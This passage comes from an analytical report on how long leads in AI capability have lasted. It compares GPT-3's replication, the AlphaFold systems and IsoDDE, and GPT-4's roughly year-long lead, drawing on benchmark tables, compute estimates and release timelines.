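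Many researchers doubted that building ever larger language models would produce useful results. Brown and colleagues cite critics who noted that doubling the size of the largest models had raised the record on the LAMBADA benchmark by only 1.5 points, and argued against further huge increases in hardware and data. GPT-3 was ten times larger than the previous largest model and beat the record by eight points, even without examples in its prompt.

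DeepMind's case supports Cottier's explanation quite well. Geoffrey Irving, who joined the company from OpenAI in October 2019, has said that work on larger language models began soon afterwards and that GPT-3 gave it an extra push. DeepMind trained a better model seven months after seeing GPT-3, so it evidently already had most of what it needed. The evidence on Google is weaker. Google did not have a clearly better model of its own until about November 2021, when it trained PaLM, and a former Google engineer's view that the company could have built GPT-3 first is easy to hold in hindsight.

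Most of the 23 months had passed before Meta began the OPT project, which took about 78 days from start to trained model, including 33 days for the training run. In the meantime, chips had improved and Nvidia had released software for training very large models, so Meta might not have been able to do the same work as quickly in 2020.

If doubt was the main obstacle for the strongest rivals, OpenAI shortened its own lead just by announcing GPT-3. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up imitators, ahead of donated computing time and free software. The technical details helped less. Publishing all the training settings saved an imitator perhaps 8% of the total compute, and the lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI by about two months. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its work on scaling,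 another developer would have needed about six months to discover one or the other, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

GPT-3 is better evidence than OpenAI Five against fast rediscovery, because several well-funded companies wanted its capabilities and still took more than a year to match them. But the companies best able to do so weren't fully trying until OpenAI had shown that the expense was worthwhile, and DeepMind then needed only seven months. OpenAI could not expect its rivals to doubt that matching GPT-4 was worth the expense.

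## AlphaFold and protein structure prediction, 2020 to 2026

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which strongly affects how it works. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments had determined the structures of around 100,000 proteins, compared with billions of known sequences. Researchers had been trying to predict shapes from sequences alone for more than 50 years, so DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, unlike OpenAI Five, had many rivals who badly wanted the same result. A blind contest had measured their progress since the 1990s.

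### AlphaFold 2's margin at CASP14

John Moult of the University of Maryland and several colleagues started the contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), in 1994, according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved but not yet released. Entrants typically get three weeks to return their predictions, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental structures. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* gives the definition:

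GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within one ångström of its true position, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within two, four and eight ångströms. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) A prediction that places 60% of these atoms within one ångström, 80% within two, 95% within four and all of them within eight scores 84.

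CASP ranks groups by adding up their z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction lies above the average entry. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that DeepMind won on its first entry, in 2018, with a total of 52.8 on the hardest targets, against 36.6 for the next group. AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 in 2020 by a far larger margin. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives its total and that of the second-placed group, BAKER, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. The table adds the errors that Jumper and colleagues reported and, from *Protein Structure Prediction*, the average TM-scores, which measure overall similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

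| CASP14 measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Summed z-score | 244.0 | 92.1 |
| Average TM-score, all 87 targets | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Average TM-score, 22 easiest targets | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Average TM-score, 23 hardest targets | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Median backbone error | 0.96 ångströms | 2.8 ångströms |

AlphaFold 2 did almost as well on the hardest targets as the next best group did on the easiest. Its median GDT_TS was 92.4, roughly the accuracy of an experimental structure, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. During the assessment, one judge, who knew DeepMind only as group 427, said the group had either come close to solving the problem or cheated somehow. There were 146 entries, so a lack of competition can't explain the margin.

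### One idea or many

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, the amino acids there probably touch in the folded protein, so the alignment contains clues to the shape. Other groups had used these clues for years.

The main part of the network, the Evoformer, processes the alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. In each of its 48 blocks, it uses the alignment to update the table, and uses the table to help determine which parts of the alignment to attend to. The entries must also be consistent with each other. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the Evoformer updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that includes the pair.

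The structure module then turns the table into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. At this stage it largely ignores the bonds between neighbours, which lets it correct one region without moving the rest of the chain. AlphaFold 2 then feeds the result back into the network to refine it, a step DeepMind called recycling.

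DeepMind first trained a network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results. It then used that network to predict the shapes of about 356,000 other proteins and kept the predictions with high confidence scores. Finally, it trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of the examples from these predictions and one quarter from the archive.

DeepMind ran ablations, removing one component at a time and retraining the network, to find out which parts mattered. Jumper and colleagues concluded that a variety of mechanisms contributed. The network was still highly accurate with only one of the Evoformer's two ways of updating triangles, but it did better with both. It was also highly accurate when trained only on experimental structures, and also training it on its own predictions improved it considerably. Recycling improved it markedly and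 added little training time.

Some parts of AlphaFold 2 can also substitute for each other, so removing one at a time understates their importance. When DeepMind reran the CASP14 targets without one of its large sequence databases, the average GDT score fell by 0.4 points. It fell by 0.7 points without another, and by 6.1 without both. The alignments matter most for proteins with few known relatives, since accuracy drops sharply when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. Even with a score six points lower, AlphaFold 2 would probably have remained well ahead of BAKER.

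In 2023, RoseTTAFold2, from Baker's laboratory, matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy on single proteins closely without triangle attention or the structure module's special form of attention. It did adopt recycling and DeepMind's way of scoring errors during training, along with a training set of AlphaFold 2's predictions. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) similarly argues that later models can do without triangle attention. So none of AlphaFold 2's best-known inventions was indispensable, but a rival needed enough good parts that worked well together. This fits Hanson's view that most innovation consists of many little things.

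Neither computing power nor data seems to explain the lead. The main training run used 128 TPU cores for about eleven days, far less hardware than the thousands of TPUs behind AlphaGo Zero, though DeepMind did not publish how much it spent on the experiments that led to the final design. The protein structures used for training were public. DeepMind also used a large custom-made sequence database, but it released this, and several other CASP teams used it.

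### Who caught up with AlphaFold 2

DeepMind announced the CASP14 result on November 30, 2020, and outlined the system at the contest's conference. It published the full method and code on July 15, 2021. In the seven and a half months between, rivals knew that the problem was solvable and roughly how DeepMind had solved it, but had to work out the details themselves.

Baker's laboratory came closest to matching AlphaFold 2. Its RoseTTAFold, published in *Science* on the same day as DeepMind's paper, used ideas from the conference talk in a design of its own. The network processes the sequence, the distances between amino acids and the 3D coordinates in three parallel tracks, and passes information among them. RoseTTAFold was better than the laboratory's CASP14 entry and approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but was still clearly behind.

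Nobody seems to have matched AlphaFold 2 without using its published method. From July 2021 there was little reason to try, because anyone could read the paper and run the program. RoseTTAFold's progress suggests that a rival might have caught up within another year or so, though the last improvements are often the hardest to make.

The best-documented replication is OpenFold, which Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University developed with several partners. DeepMind had released the trained network but not the software for training it, so the OpenFold team wrote its own, trained the network from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The team released OpenFold in mid-2022, about 19 months after CASP14 and 11 months after DeepMind's paper. AlphaFold 2 therefore passes the one-year test if the gap is counted from CASP14. The delay is weak evidence that replication was difficult,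 however, because scientists who only wanted predictions could already use AlphaFold 2. OpenFold was mainly for people who wanted to study the training or change the design.

DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022. No single group stood out, and most of the top groups used AlphaFold 2 in some form, often with better sequence alignments. The results show how quickly the field adopted DeepMind's method, but not how long other groups would have taken to match it independently.

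CAPRI, a related contest in predicting how proteins bind to each other, allows a comparison of results from before and after AlphaFold's public release. *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre‐ and Post‐AlphaFold Era* reports that the assessors ran the standard version of AlphaFold on targets from both periods. It got 14 right overall, while the best group got seven. The groups had attempted 12 of those 14 targets before the release, when only DeepMind had the system, and AlphaFold's models for these were far better than theirs. Its lead in the overall totals therefore came largely from that period.

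### AlphaFold 3 and its replications

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of it, announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. This time the paper described the method but came without code. Outsiders had to use a website that limited the number of predictions and the choice of molecules. DeepMind released the code in November 2024 under a non-commercial licence, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). In 2026, DeepMind was still the only source of the trained parameters, and its terms still restricted the outputs to non-commercial use, according to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026).

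These restrictions gave companies a strong reason to build their own versions, and the startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024. On PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 protein–molecule complexes, Chai-1 correctly placed 77% of the drug-like molecules, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. A rival had therefore matched AlphaFold 3 on this test in four months, before DeepMind released any code. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a preprint on their own model, Boltz-1, on November 20. DeepMind released its code the same month, so the Boltz team must have done most of its work from the paper.

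The match did not extend to everything AlphaFold 3 could do. The hardest part was predicting how antibodies, the basis of many modern medicines, attach to their targets. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), from the company Aureka, compares several open models with its own, OpenDDE. One of its tests uses 164 recently released antibody complexes that could not have been in the earlier models' training data. A prediction counts as correct if it scores above 0.23 on DockQ, a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the two molecules fit together.

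| Open model | Developer | Released | Correct antibody predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 16.7% |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 25.0% |
| OpenFold3 (preview) | OpenFold | 2025 | 21.9% |
| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | early 2026 | 50.0% |
| ESMFold2 | Biohub | May 2026 | 51.0% |
| OpenDDE | Aureka | July 2026 | 66.4% |

Other evidence also suggests the early replications were weaker than AlphaFold 3. According to Neurosnap's *OpenFold3*, OpenFold's technical paper reports that the OpenFold3 preview was slightly behind AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and furthest behind on antibodies. AlphaFold 3 performed best on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of drug-like molecules, particularly on complexes unlike those in its training data. PoseBusters therefore probably made Chai-1 look closer to AlphaFold 3 than it was.

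Other models broadly matched AlphaFold 3 in the first half of 2026. According to Apheris, a company that supplies such models to drug makers, TikTok's owner ByteDance reported that Protenix-v1 performed on the level of AlphaFold 3 under matched conditions. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, released ESMFold2 on May 27. Tamarind Bio, which had seen many earlier models do worse in independent tests than their developers had reported, ran its own comparisons. *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that ESMFold2, OpenDDE and Protenix-v2, ByteDance's next version, all beat AlphaFold 3. Depending on the task, AlphaFold 3's lead lasted between four months and about two years.

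DeepMind's paper clearly helped these rivals. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* collects seven open models, including OpenFold3, Chai-1, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, whose designs are similar enough for one program to run them all. The rivals had more trouble matching AlphaFold 3's accuracy than reproducing its general design. Larger scale seems to have helped. Aureka found that accuracy on antibodies rises fairly smoothly with the amount of training, although some models don't fit the trend. OpenDDE made one of AlphaFold 3's main internal representations three times as wide, and its training took about 414,000 GPU-hours.

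### Isomorphic's unpublished system

On February 10, 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a much stronger system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), a 27-page technical report, gives benchmark results but very few details about the method. The company released neither code nor trained parameters, and outsiders cannot use the system even through a website.

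The reported gains are large. On FoldBench, another public benchmark, IsoDDE predicted 75.6% of antibody complexes correctly, against 47.9% for AlphaFold 3, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. For drug-like molecules, the scores were 76.0% and 64.9%. On the part of Runs N' Poses least like the training data, IsoDDE scored 50% and AlphaFold 3 scored 23.3%. IsoDDE also estimates how strongly a drug will bind. On one standard benchmark, its estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with measured values, compared with 0.78 for a leading physics-based method that needs far more computation.

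Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reported that AlQuraishi considered IsoDDE an advance on the scale of an AlphaFold 4, but said that outsiders knew nothing of the details. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, attributed the progress to computing power, data and algorithms, and the company had no plans to explain it further. It was unclear whether IsoDDE owed its accuracy to private data from drug companies. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, doubted that it did, because his team was still getting large gains from public data.

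OpenDDE's results support Corso, at least for antibodies. Aureka's team trained the model on public structures and sequences, and in July 2026 it predicted 70.0% of the FoldBench antibody complexes correctly. In five months, without access to IsoDDE or its method, Aureka had closed about four fifths of the gap between AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE with an open model. Aureka describes this as IsoDDE-level accuracy in the paper's abstract, but acknowledges a remaining gap in the discussion of scaling. It does not claim that OpenDDE matches IsoDDE on drug-like molecules, which the team did not optimise it for, and OpenDDE does not yet estimate how strongly a drug binds.

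Tetra-1, a language model from the Chinese startup SimpleX, works directly on protein structures and alternates between reasoning in words and generating structures. SimpleX opened a preview to outside users on November 10, 2026. The technology site 机器之心 (2026) reported in *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* that Tetra-1 beat both AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE in public tests on new structures without known relatives and on complicated contacts between several molecules. IsoDDE's lead on those tests lasted nine months. The result does not show whether anyone has matched IsoDDE's estimates of binding strength.

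Outsiders can run their own models on the same public benchmarks, but, as Morehead pointed out in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, they can't verify IsoDDE's scores without some way to query the system. Isomorphic still described IsoDDE as proprietary on November 17, when it announced that it had raised $5 billion (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The company could settle much of the doubt without revealing its method. AlphaFold 2's method was also unpublished when the system entered CASP14, but the result was credible because DeepMind had to submit its predictions before the answers were public.

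### Did withholding the method help?

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | IsoDDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2020 | May 2024 | February 2026 |
| Method published | July 2021 | May 2024 | no |
| Code released | July 2021 | November 2024, non-commercial | no |
| Time until a rival matched it | about 19 months | 4 months on one drug benchmark, about 2 years on antibodies | 9 months on some tests |

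Rivals have so far needed less time to match parts of IsoDDE, whose method is secret, than they needed to match AlphaFold 2, or AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, even though DeepMind published both of those methods. This suggests that secrecy is not the main reason a lead lasts. Pat Walters, a computational chemist, had already argued in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, after another company withheld details of its training data, that showing something can be done inspires others to work out how, even if the first group doesn't explain its method.

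The comparison is rough, because each system had different rivals. OpenFold's developers could already use AlphaFold 2, so they had less reason to hurry than companies whose business needed a commercial version of AlphaFold 3. By 2026 the field also had more money, larger models and working open programs to start from, many of them based on AlphaFold 3's published design. If DeepMind had kept that design secret too, Aureka would have had to start from a much weaker model, and IsoDDE's lead on antibodies would probably have lasted longer.

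## GPT-4's lead in general capability, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI kept GPT-4's method secret from the start, as Isomorphic Labs later did with IsoDDE. Unlike Isomorphic, OpenAI sold access to its model, so outsiders could test it and rivals knew what they had to match. Google, Anthropic and Meta were all spending heavily to build a general-purpose model as good as GPT-4. Anthropic was the first to clearly succeed, almost exactly a year after GPT-4's release.

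### How far ahead GPT-4 was

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Like GPT-3, it predicts how a text continues, though it also accepts images. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares its scores with the best published results from other developers:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | Best rival language model | Best system tuned for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 86.4% | 70.7% | 75.2% |
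| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 92.0% | 58.8% | 87.3% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 67.0% | 26.2% | 65.8% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | 70.8 | 88.4 |

GPT-4 beat the other language models on all seven benchmarks in the comparison, and DROP was the only one on which a specially tuned system did better. GPT-4's score on GSM-8K, the mathematics benchmark, is somewhat inflated because OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice questions in the model's training data.

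OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 70.0% on MMLU, almost the same as Google's best. In published results, OpenAI had no large advantage in early 2023 until GPT-4 gave it the lead.

### Epoch AI's 352 days

Epoch AI published its study of leads in July 2026, and its *Epoch Brief* (2026) summarised it as GPT-4's record run. The study uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 168 models released since January 2023. It keeps only the models that scored higher than every earlier one and counts the days from each of these releases to the next.

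GPT-4 scores 125.82 on the index. The first model to beat it was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, with 126.86. Epoch AI dates Claude 3 Opus to February 29, 2024, the date in its version name, which makes GPT-4's lead 352 days. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus to the public on March 4, ten days before the first anniversary of GPT-4's release, so the lead in public availability was 356 days, including the leap day.

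The method is far too imprecise for ten days to matter. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-4, 121.38 to 133.35, contains the whole range for Claude 3 Opus. The one-year test depends on when a rival equaled GPT-4, not when one clearly beat it. Requiring a rival's entire range to lie above GPT-4's would therefore be too strict, and would extend the lead to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

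The uncertainty could also mean the lead was shorter. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores 121.73, four points below the original. Anthropic's August 2023 update of Claude Instant scores 120.88, so Anthropic came within a point of the June version in two months. But Claude Instant was Anthropic's small, cheap model, and it scores higher than the larger Claude 2, which suggests the index is noisy for models of this period.

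GPT-4's lead is hard to measure, partly because many of the harder benchmarks came out after it did, and some never had results for the original version. When Epoch AI compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, it had no scores for the March 2023 version on three tests and used scores from later versions of GPT-4 instead.

Daily users of the models also thought the lead had lasted about a year. In *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, software developer Willison (2024) wrote on March 8 that GPT-4 had been the undisputed leader until four weeks earlier. The post lists four models released since mid-February that were near or above GPT-4's level: Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. Willison had already switched to Claude 3 Opus for programming.

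Epoch AI's study also excludes models released before 2023. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that an earlier model led for longer, but bases this on provisional, highly uncertain scores. GPT-3's public lead of at least 14 months is a reason to doubt that judgment.

### The Arena's ranking

GPT-4 kept first place slightly longer in the Arena's popular vote. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* reported in late March 2024 that Claude 3 Opus had pushed GPT-4 out of first place for the first time. These were some of the ratings:

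| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1253 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 1251 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 1248 |
| Gemini Pro | 1203 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1198 |
| GPT-4 (original, March 2023) | 1185 |
| Mistral Large | 1157 |
| Claude 1 | 1146 |

A two-point gap means that voters should prefer Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4 Turbo 50.3% of the time, and the Arena listed the top three models as joint first. Counting from GPT-4's release, OpenAI had held first place for about 54 weeks. (The Arena opened only in May 2023, so there are no votes from the first weeks.)

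But Claude 3 Opus had to beat GPT-4 Turbo, an improved model that OpenAI released in November 2023. To match GPT-4, a model only had to reach the original version's score. Claude 3 Opus scored 68 points higher than that, enough to win 60% of contests against it. A version of Google's Gemini Pro that entered the ranking in January 2024 also scored higher than the original GPT-4. By this count, GPT-4's lead in the Arena lasted ten to eleven months. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Gemini Pro could search the internet, which can help a model win votes.

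Voters also saw a smaller difference between GPT-4 and its early rivals than the benchmarks measured. The first Claude model, which Anthropic released on the same day as GPT-4, was only 39 points behind, so voters would still prefer it 44% of the time.

### Did Gemini Ultra match GPT-4 first?

Google announced Gemini Ultra, the largest model in its Gemini family, on December 6, 2023, and opened it to paying users on February 8, 2024. If Gemini Ultra matched GPT-4, then GPT-4's lead lasted 267 days measured by announcement dates, or 331 days measured by availability.

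Google's main evidence was an MMLU score of 90.0%, compared with GPT-4's 86.4%, but the two companies had run the test differently. OpenAI put five example questions in the prompt and took GPT-4's answer. Google had Gemini Ultra reason through each question 32 times and used the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. With Google's method, GPT-4 scored 87.3%, so Gemini Ultra was still ahead, but with OpenAI's method, Gemini Ultra scored only 83.7%. Gemini Ultra did better than GPT-4 on HumanEval, with 74.4% against 67.0%, and worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 87.8% against 95.3%.

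Reviewers also disagreed about whether Gemini Ultra matched GPT-4. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* reports that Gemini Ultra lagged behind GPT-4 Turbo in several ways, and that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were too similar to pick a winner. The four weeks in Willison's post begin the day after Gemini Ultra became available, and the post doesn't list it among the models that broke the GPT-4 barrier. Romero's *The GPT-4 Generation* (2024) puts Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 in the same class and asks why the best models all ended up at about the same level.

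Gemini Ultra has no score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and was missing from the Arena, so neither ranking can show whether it matched GPT-4. It was probably close to the original GPT-4 and somewhat worse than GPT-4 Turbo. If a rough match is enough to end the lead, the lead lasted about eleven months.

### Counting from August 2022

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* states that training finished in August 2022. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put the gap at 218 days, which implies that training finished on August 8.

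OpenAI spent those months testing and refining the model. It recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behavior, trained GPT-4 to refuse certain requests, and used data from ChatGPT and other earlier models to make it invent fewer facts. Most of GPT-4's measured ability already existed in August 2022, before this work, since the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams with and without training on human feedback. But OpenAI's outside experts found the unrefined model hard to use, so it was not yet a finished product.

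Counting from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, to the release of Claude 3 Opus gives a lead of 574 days, or about 19 months. This compares one company's internal date with another's release date, the same mistake that Alder's chief executive made. Anthropic also had a working model before it released one, so a fair count would end when Claude 3 Opus finished training.

Anthropic has not published the date Claude 3 finished training, but it gave August 2023 as the cutoff for the model's training data. Training therefore probably ended in August 2023 or later, at least a year after GPT-4's. If Anthropic spent three months refining and testing the model before releasing it, the internal lead was about 16 months. Google said in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training and announced the finished models in December, so Gemini Ultra finished training between nine and 16 months after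 GPT-4.

GPT-4's availability date is also somewhat unclear, because outsiders were using a version of the model five weeks before its official release. Microsoft opened a new Bing chatbot to its first testers on February 7, 2023, and later confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. The testers didn't know this at the time, and nobody had benchmarked that version.

| How to count | Start | End | Length |
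|---|---|---|---|
| Release to release, Gemini Ultra | March 14, 2023 | February 8, 2024 | 331 days |
| Epoch AI's count, Claude 3 Opus | March 14, 2023 | February 29, 2024 | 352 days |
| Release to release, Claude 3 Opus | March 14, 2023 | March 4, 2024 | 356 days |
| First place in the Arena | March 14, 2023 | late March 2024 | about 54 weeks |
| Bing preview to Claude 3 Opus | February 7, 2023 | March 4, 2024 | 391 days |
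| End of training, Claude 3 Opus | August 2022 | August 2023 or later | probably a year or more |

GPT-4's lead lasted slightly less than a year by official release dates and probably a year or more by internal dates, at least against Anthropic. It was several times as long as any lead since.

### Computing power

GPT-4 was much larger than anything its rivals released in 2023. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, in units of 10^24 FLOP, are:

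| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 | none |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 3.9 | 119.4 |
| Llama 2-70B | Meta | July 2023 | 0.8 | 113.2 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 | 111.4 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | February 2024 | 11 | 120.9 |

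Claude 2 and Falcon-180B used less than a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, and Llama 2-70B used about a twenty-sixth. Epoch AI rates the GPT-4 compute estimate as likely and the Claude 2 estimate as speculative. PaLM 2, Google's main model in mid-2023, is missing from the table. According to press reports, it had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of GPT-4's compute.

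Compute alone doesn't explain the scores, since Falcon-180B used nearly five times as much as Llama 2-70B and did no better. But a rival with a fifth of GPT-4's compute would have needed far better methods than OpenAI's to equal it, and nobody seems to have had them in 2023. As far as outsiders can tell, rivals had matched GPT-4's compute by the time they matched its performance. Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much as GPT-4, according to outside estimates. Anthropic has not disclosed how much it used for Claude 3 Opus.

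So the delay comes down largely to how long a rival needed to carry out a training run of that size.

### How much of the year the work itself took

OpenAI never published the length of GPT-4's training run. Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a software company's summary of leaked figures, puts it at 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, so for 95 days:

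25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP

GPT-4's estimated compute is a third of that, which is a normal utilization rate for a large cluster. The figures are at least consistent, although Epoch AI's estimate probably draws on the same leak. *GPT 4*, a commentator's data sheet on the model, also lists the training period as May to August 2022.

Suppose on the day GPT-4 was released, a rival decided to match it. In the first case below, the rival already has the chips, can start training at once, and spends as long as OpenAI did on refinement and testing. In the second, it needs 120 days to obtain chips and prepare the run, but spends only 120 days on refinement and testing. Both 120-day figures are assumptions.

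| Step | Chips ready, OpenAI's pace | Chips to obtain, faster testing |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining chips and preparing | 0 days | 120 days |
| Training | 95 days | 95 days |
| Refining and testing | 218 days | 120 days |
| Total | 313 days | 335 days |
| Release | January 21, 2024 | February 12, 2024 |

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus 356 days after GPT-4, so these steps take up 88% of the year in the first case and 94% in the second. Four months is a reasonable allowance for getting chips, because Nvidia could not meet demand for its new H100 in 2023 and many buyers waited longer.

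A rival that already had the chips and spent only four months on testing would have needed 215 days and could have released its model in mid-October 2023, but none did. Companies had also known since ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, more than three months before GPT-4's, that they needed better models. Training a large model therefore accounts for most of the year, but something else must have delayed the companies that already had enough hardware, most clearly Google.

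### Google's two laboratories

Google designs its own AI chips, so the shortage of Nvidia chips affected it much less. In April 2022 it had released PaLM, then one of the world's largest language models, and it had the hardware to train a larger one. But it had no model of GPT-4's size ready in March 2023.

One likely reason is that Google had two AI laboratories with separate language models. Google Brain had helped build PaLM, while DeepMind had built Gopher and its successor, Chinchilla. Google announced on April 20, 2023 that it would merge the laboratories into Google DeepMind. On May 10, it said that their joint model, Gemini, was in training.

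The merger itself can't have delayed Google much if the new model was already in training by then. The earlier split between the two laboratories may have delayed it more, because neither had committed enough of Google's chips to one very large model. This resembles the delay after GPT-3, when the richest companies had the means to match OpenAI but had other priorities.

Google was slow to start Gemini, but it then moved about as fast as OpenAI, on a schedule close to the one in the worked example. It said in May 2023 that Gemini was in training, announced Gemini Ultra seven months later, and opened it to users in February 2024. That took about nine months, compared with about ten for OpenAI from the start of GPT-4's training to its release.

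### Anthropic's money

Anthropic, by contrast, had the expertise but far less money. Its founders, who started the company in 2021, were former OpenAI employees, including several who had worked on GPT-3. In spring 2023 the press reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a much more capable model. The model would need about 10^25 FLOP, half of GPT-4's estimated compute.

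The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reports a leaked figure of $63 million for GPT-4's final training run. Anthropic could have paid that much in early 2023, but the final run is only part of the expense. By Cottier's estimates, experiments and failed runs roughly quadrupled the computing cost of GPT-3. The same ratio would put GPT-4 at around $260 million, excluding salaries and the cost of serving users.

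Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion that September, and Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion in October, both in stages. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus a little over five months after the Amazon deal. That is less than the 215 days the worked example allows for training and testing, so Anthropic had probably started the training run before Amazon's money arrived. Expecting more money may still have helped Anthropic commit to the run, and the new funds could pay for the later stages.

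Anthropic produced the first clear match for GPT-4, ahead of richer companies. Microsoft was backing OpenAI, and Google had more chips than either startup. A shortage of money could explain why Anthropic didn't match GPT-4 in 2023, but not why Google also failed to.

### Data and human feedback

GPT-4's training data was another possible advantage. OpenAI disclosed only that it used public data, such as internet text, and data licensed from other companies. The leaked figure for the size of the training set is 13 trillion tokens, more than three times the amount reported for PaLM 2 and over six times what Meta used for Llama 2. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki credited GPT-4's accuracy partly to its larger size and partly to more training data.

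A large public company without GPT-4's dataset could assemble one of similar size within about a year, even though a developer has to collect, clean and test the data before training begins. Meta trained its next generation of models on more than 15 trillion tokens of public data and released the first of them in April 2024.

OpenAI also had more feedback from users than its rivals. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million users by the end of January 2023, and OpenAI could see their prompts. In OpenAI's test on 5,214 of these prompts, human judges preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time.

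This feedback helped make GPT-4 a good product, but it probably does not explain why rivals stayed behind. Training on human feedback did not change GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams, so it cannot explain the lead on MMLU. It should matter more in the Arena, where people vote for the answers they like, but Claude 1 was already close to GPT-4 there despite having far fewer users.

### What OpenAI withheld

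OpenAI had published most of GPT-3's design, but it withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, part of a review of AI companies' transparency, still quoted that passage when discussing the dataset and recorded no new disclosure.

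OpenAI did describe one result in some detail. It had predicted GPT-4's final error, or loss, from much smaller models, using the formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants, with b negative. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used it to predict GPT-4's loss accurately. If b were −0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, and four such increases would reduce it to 40% of its original value. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on most of the HumanEval problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

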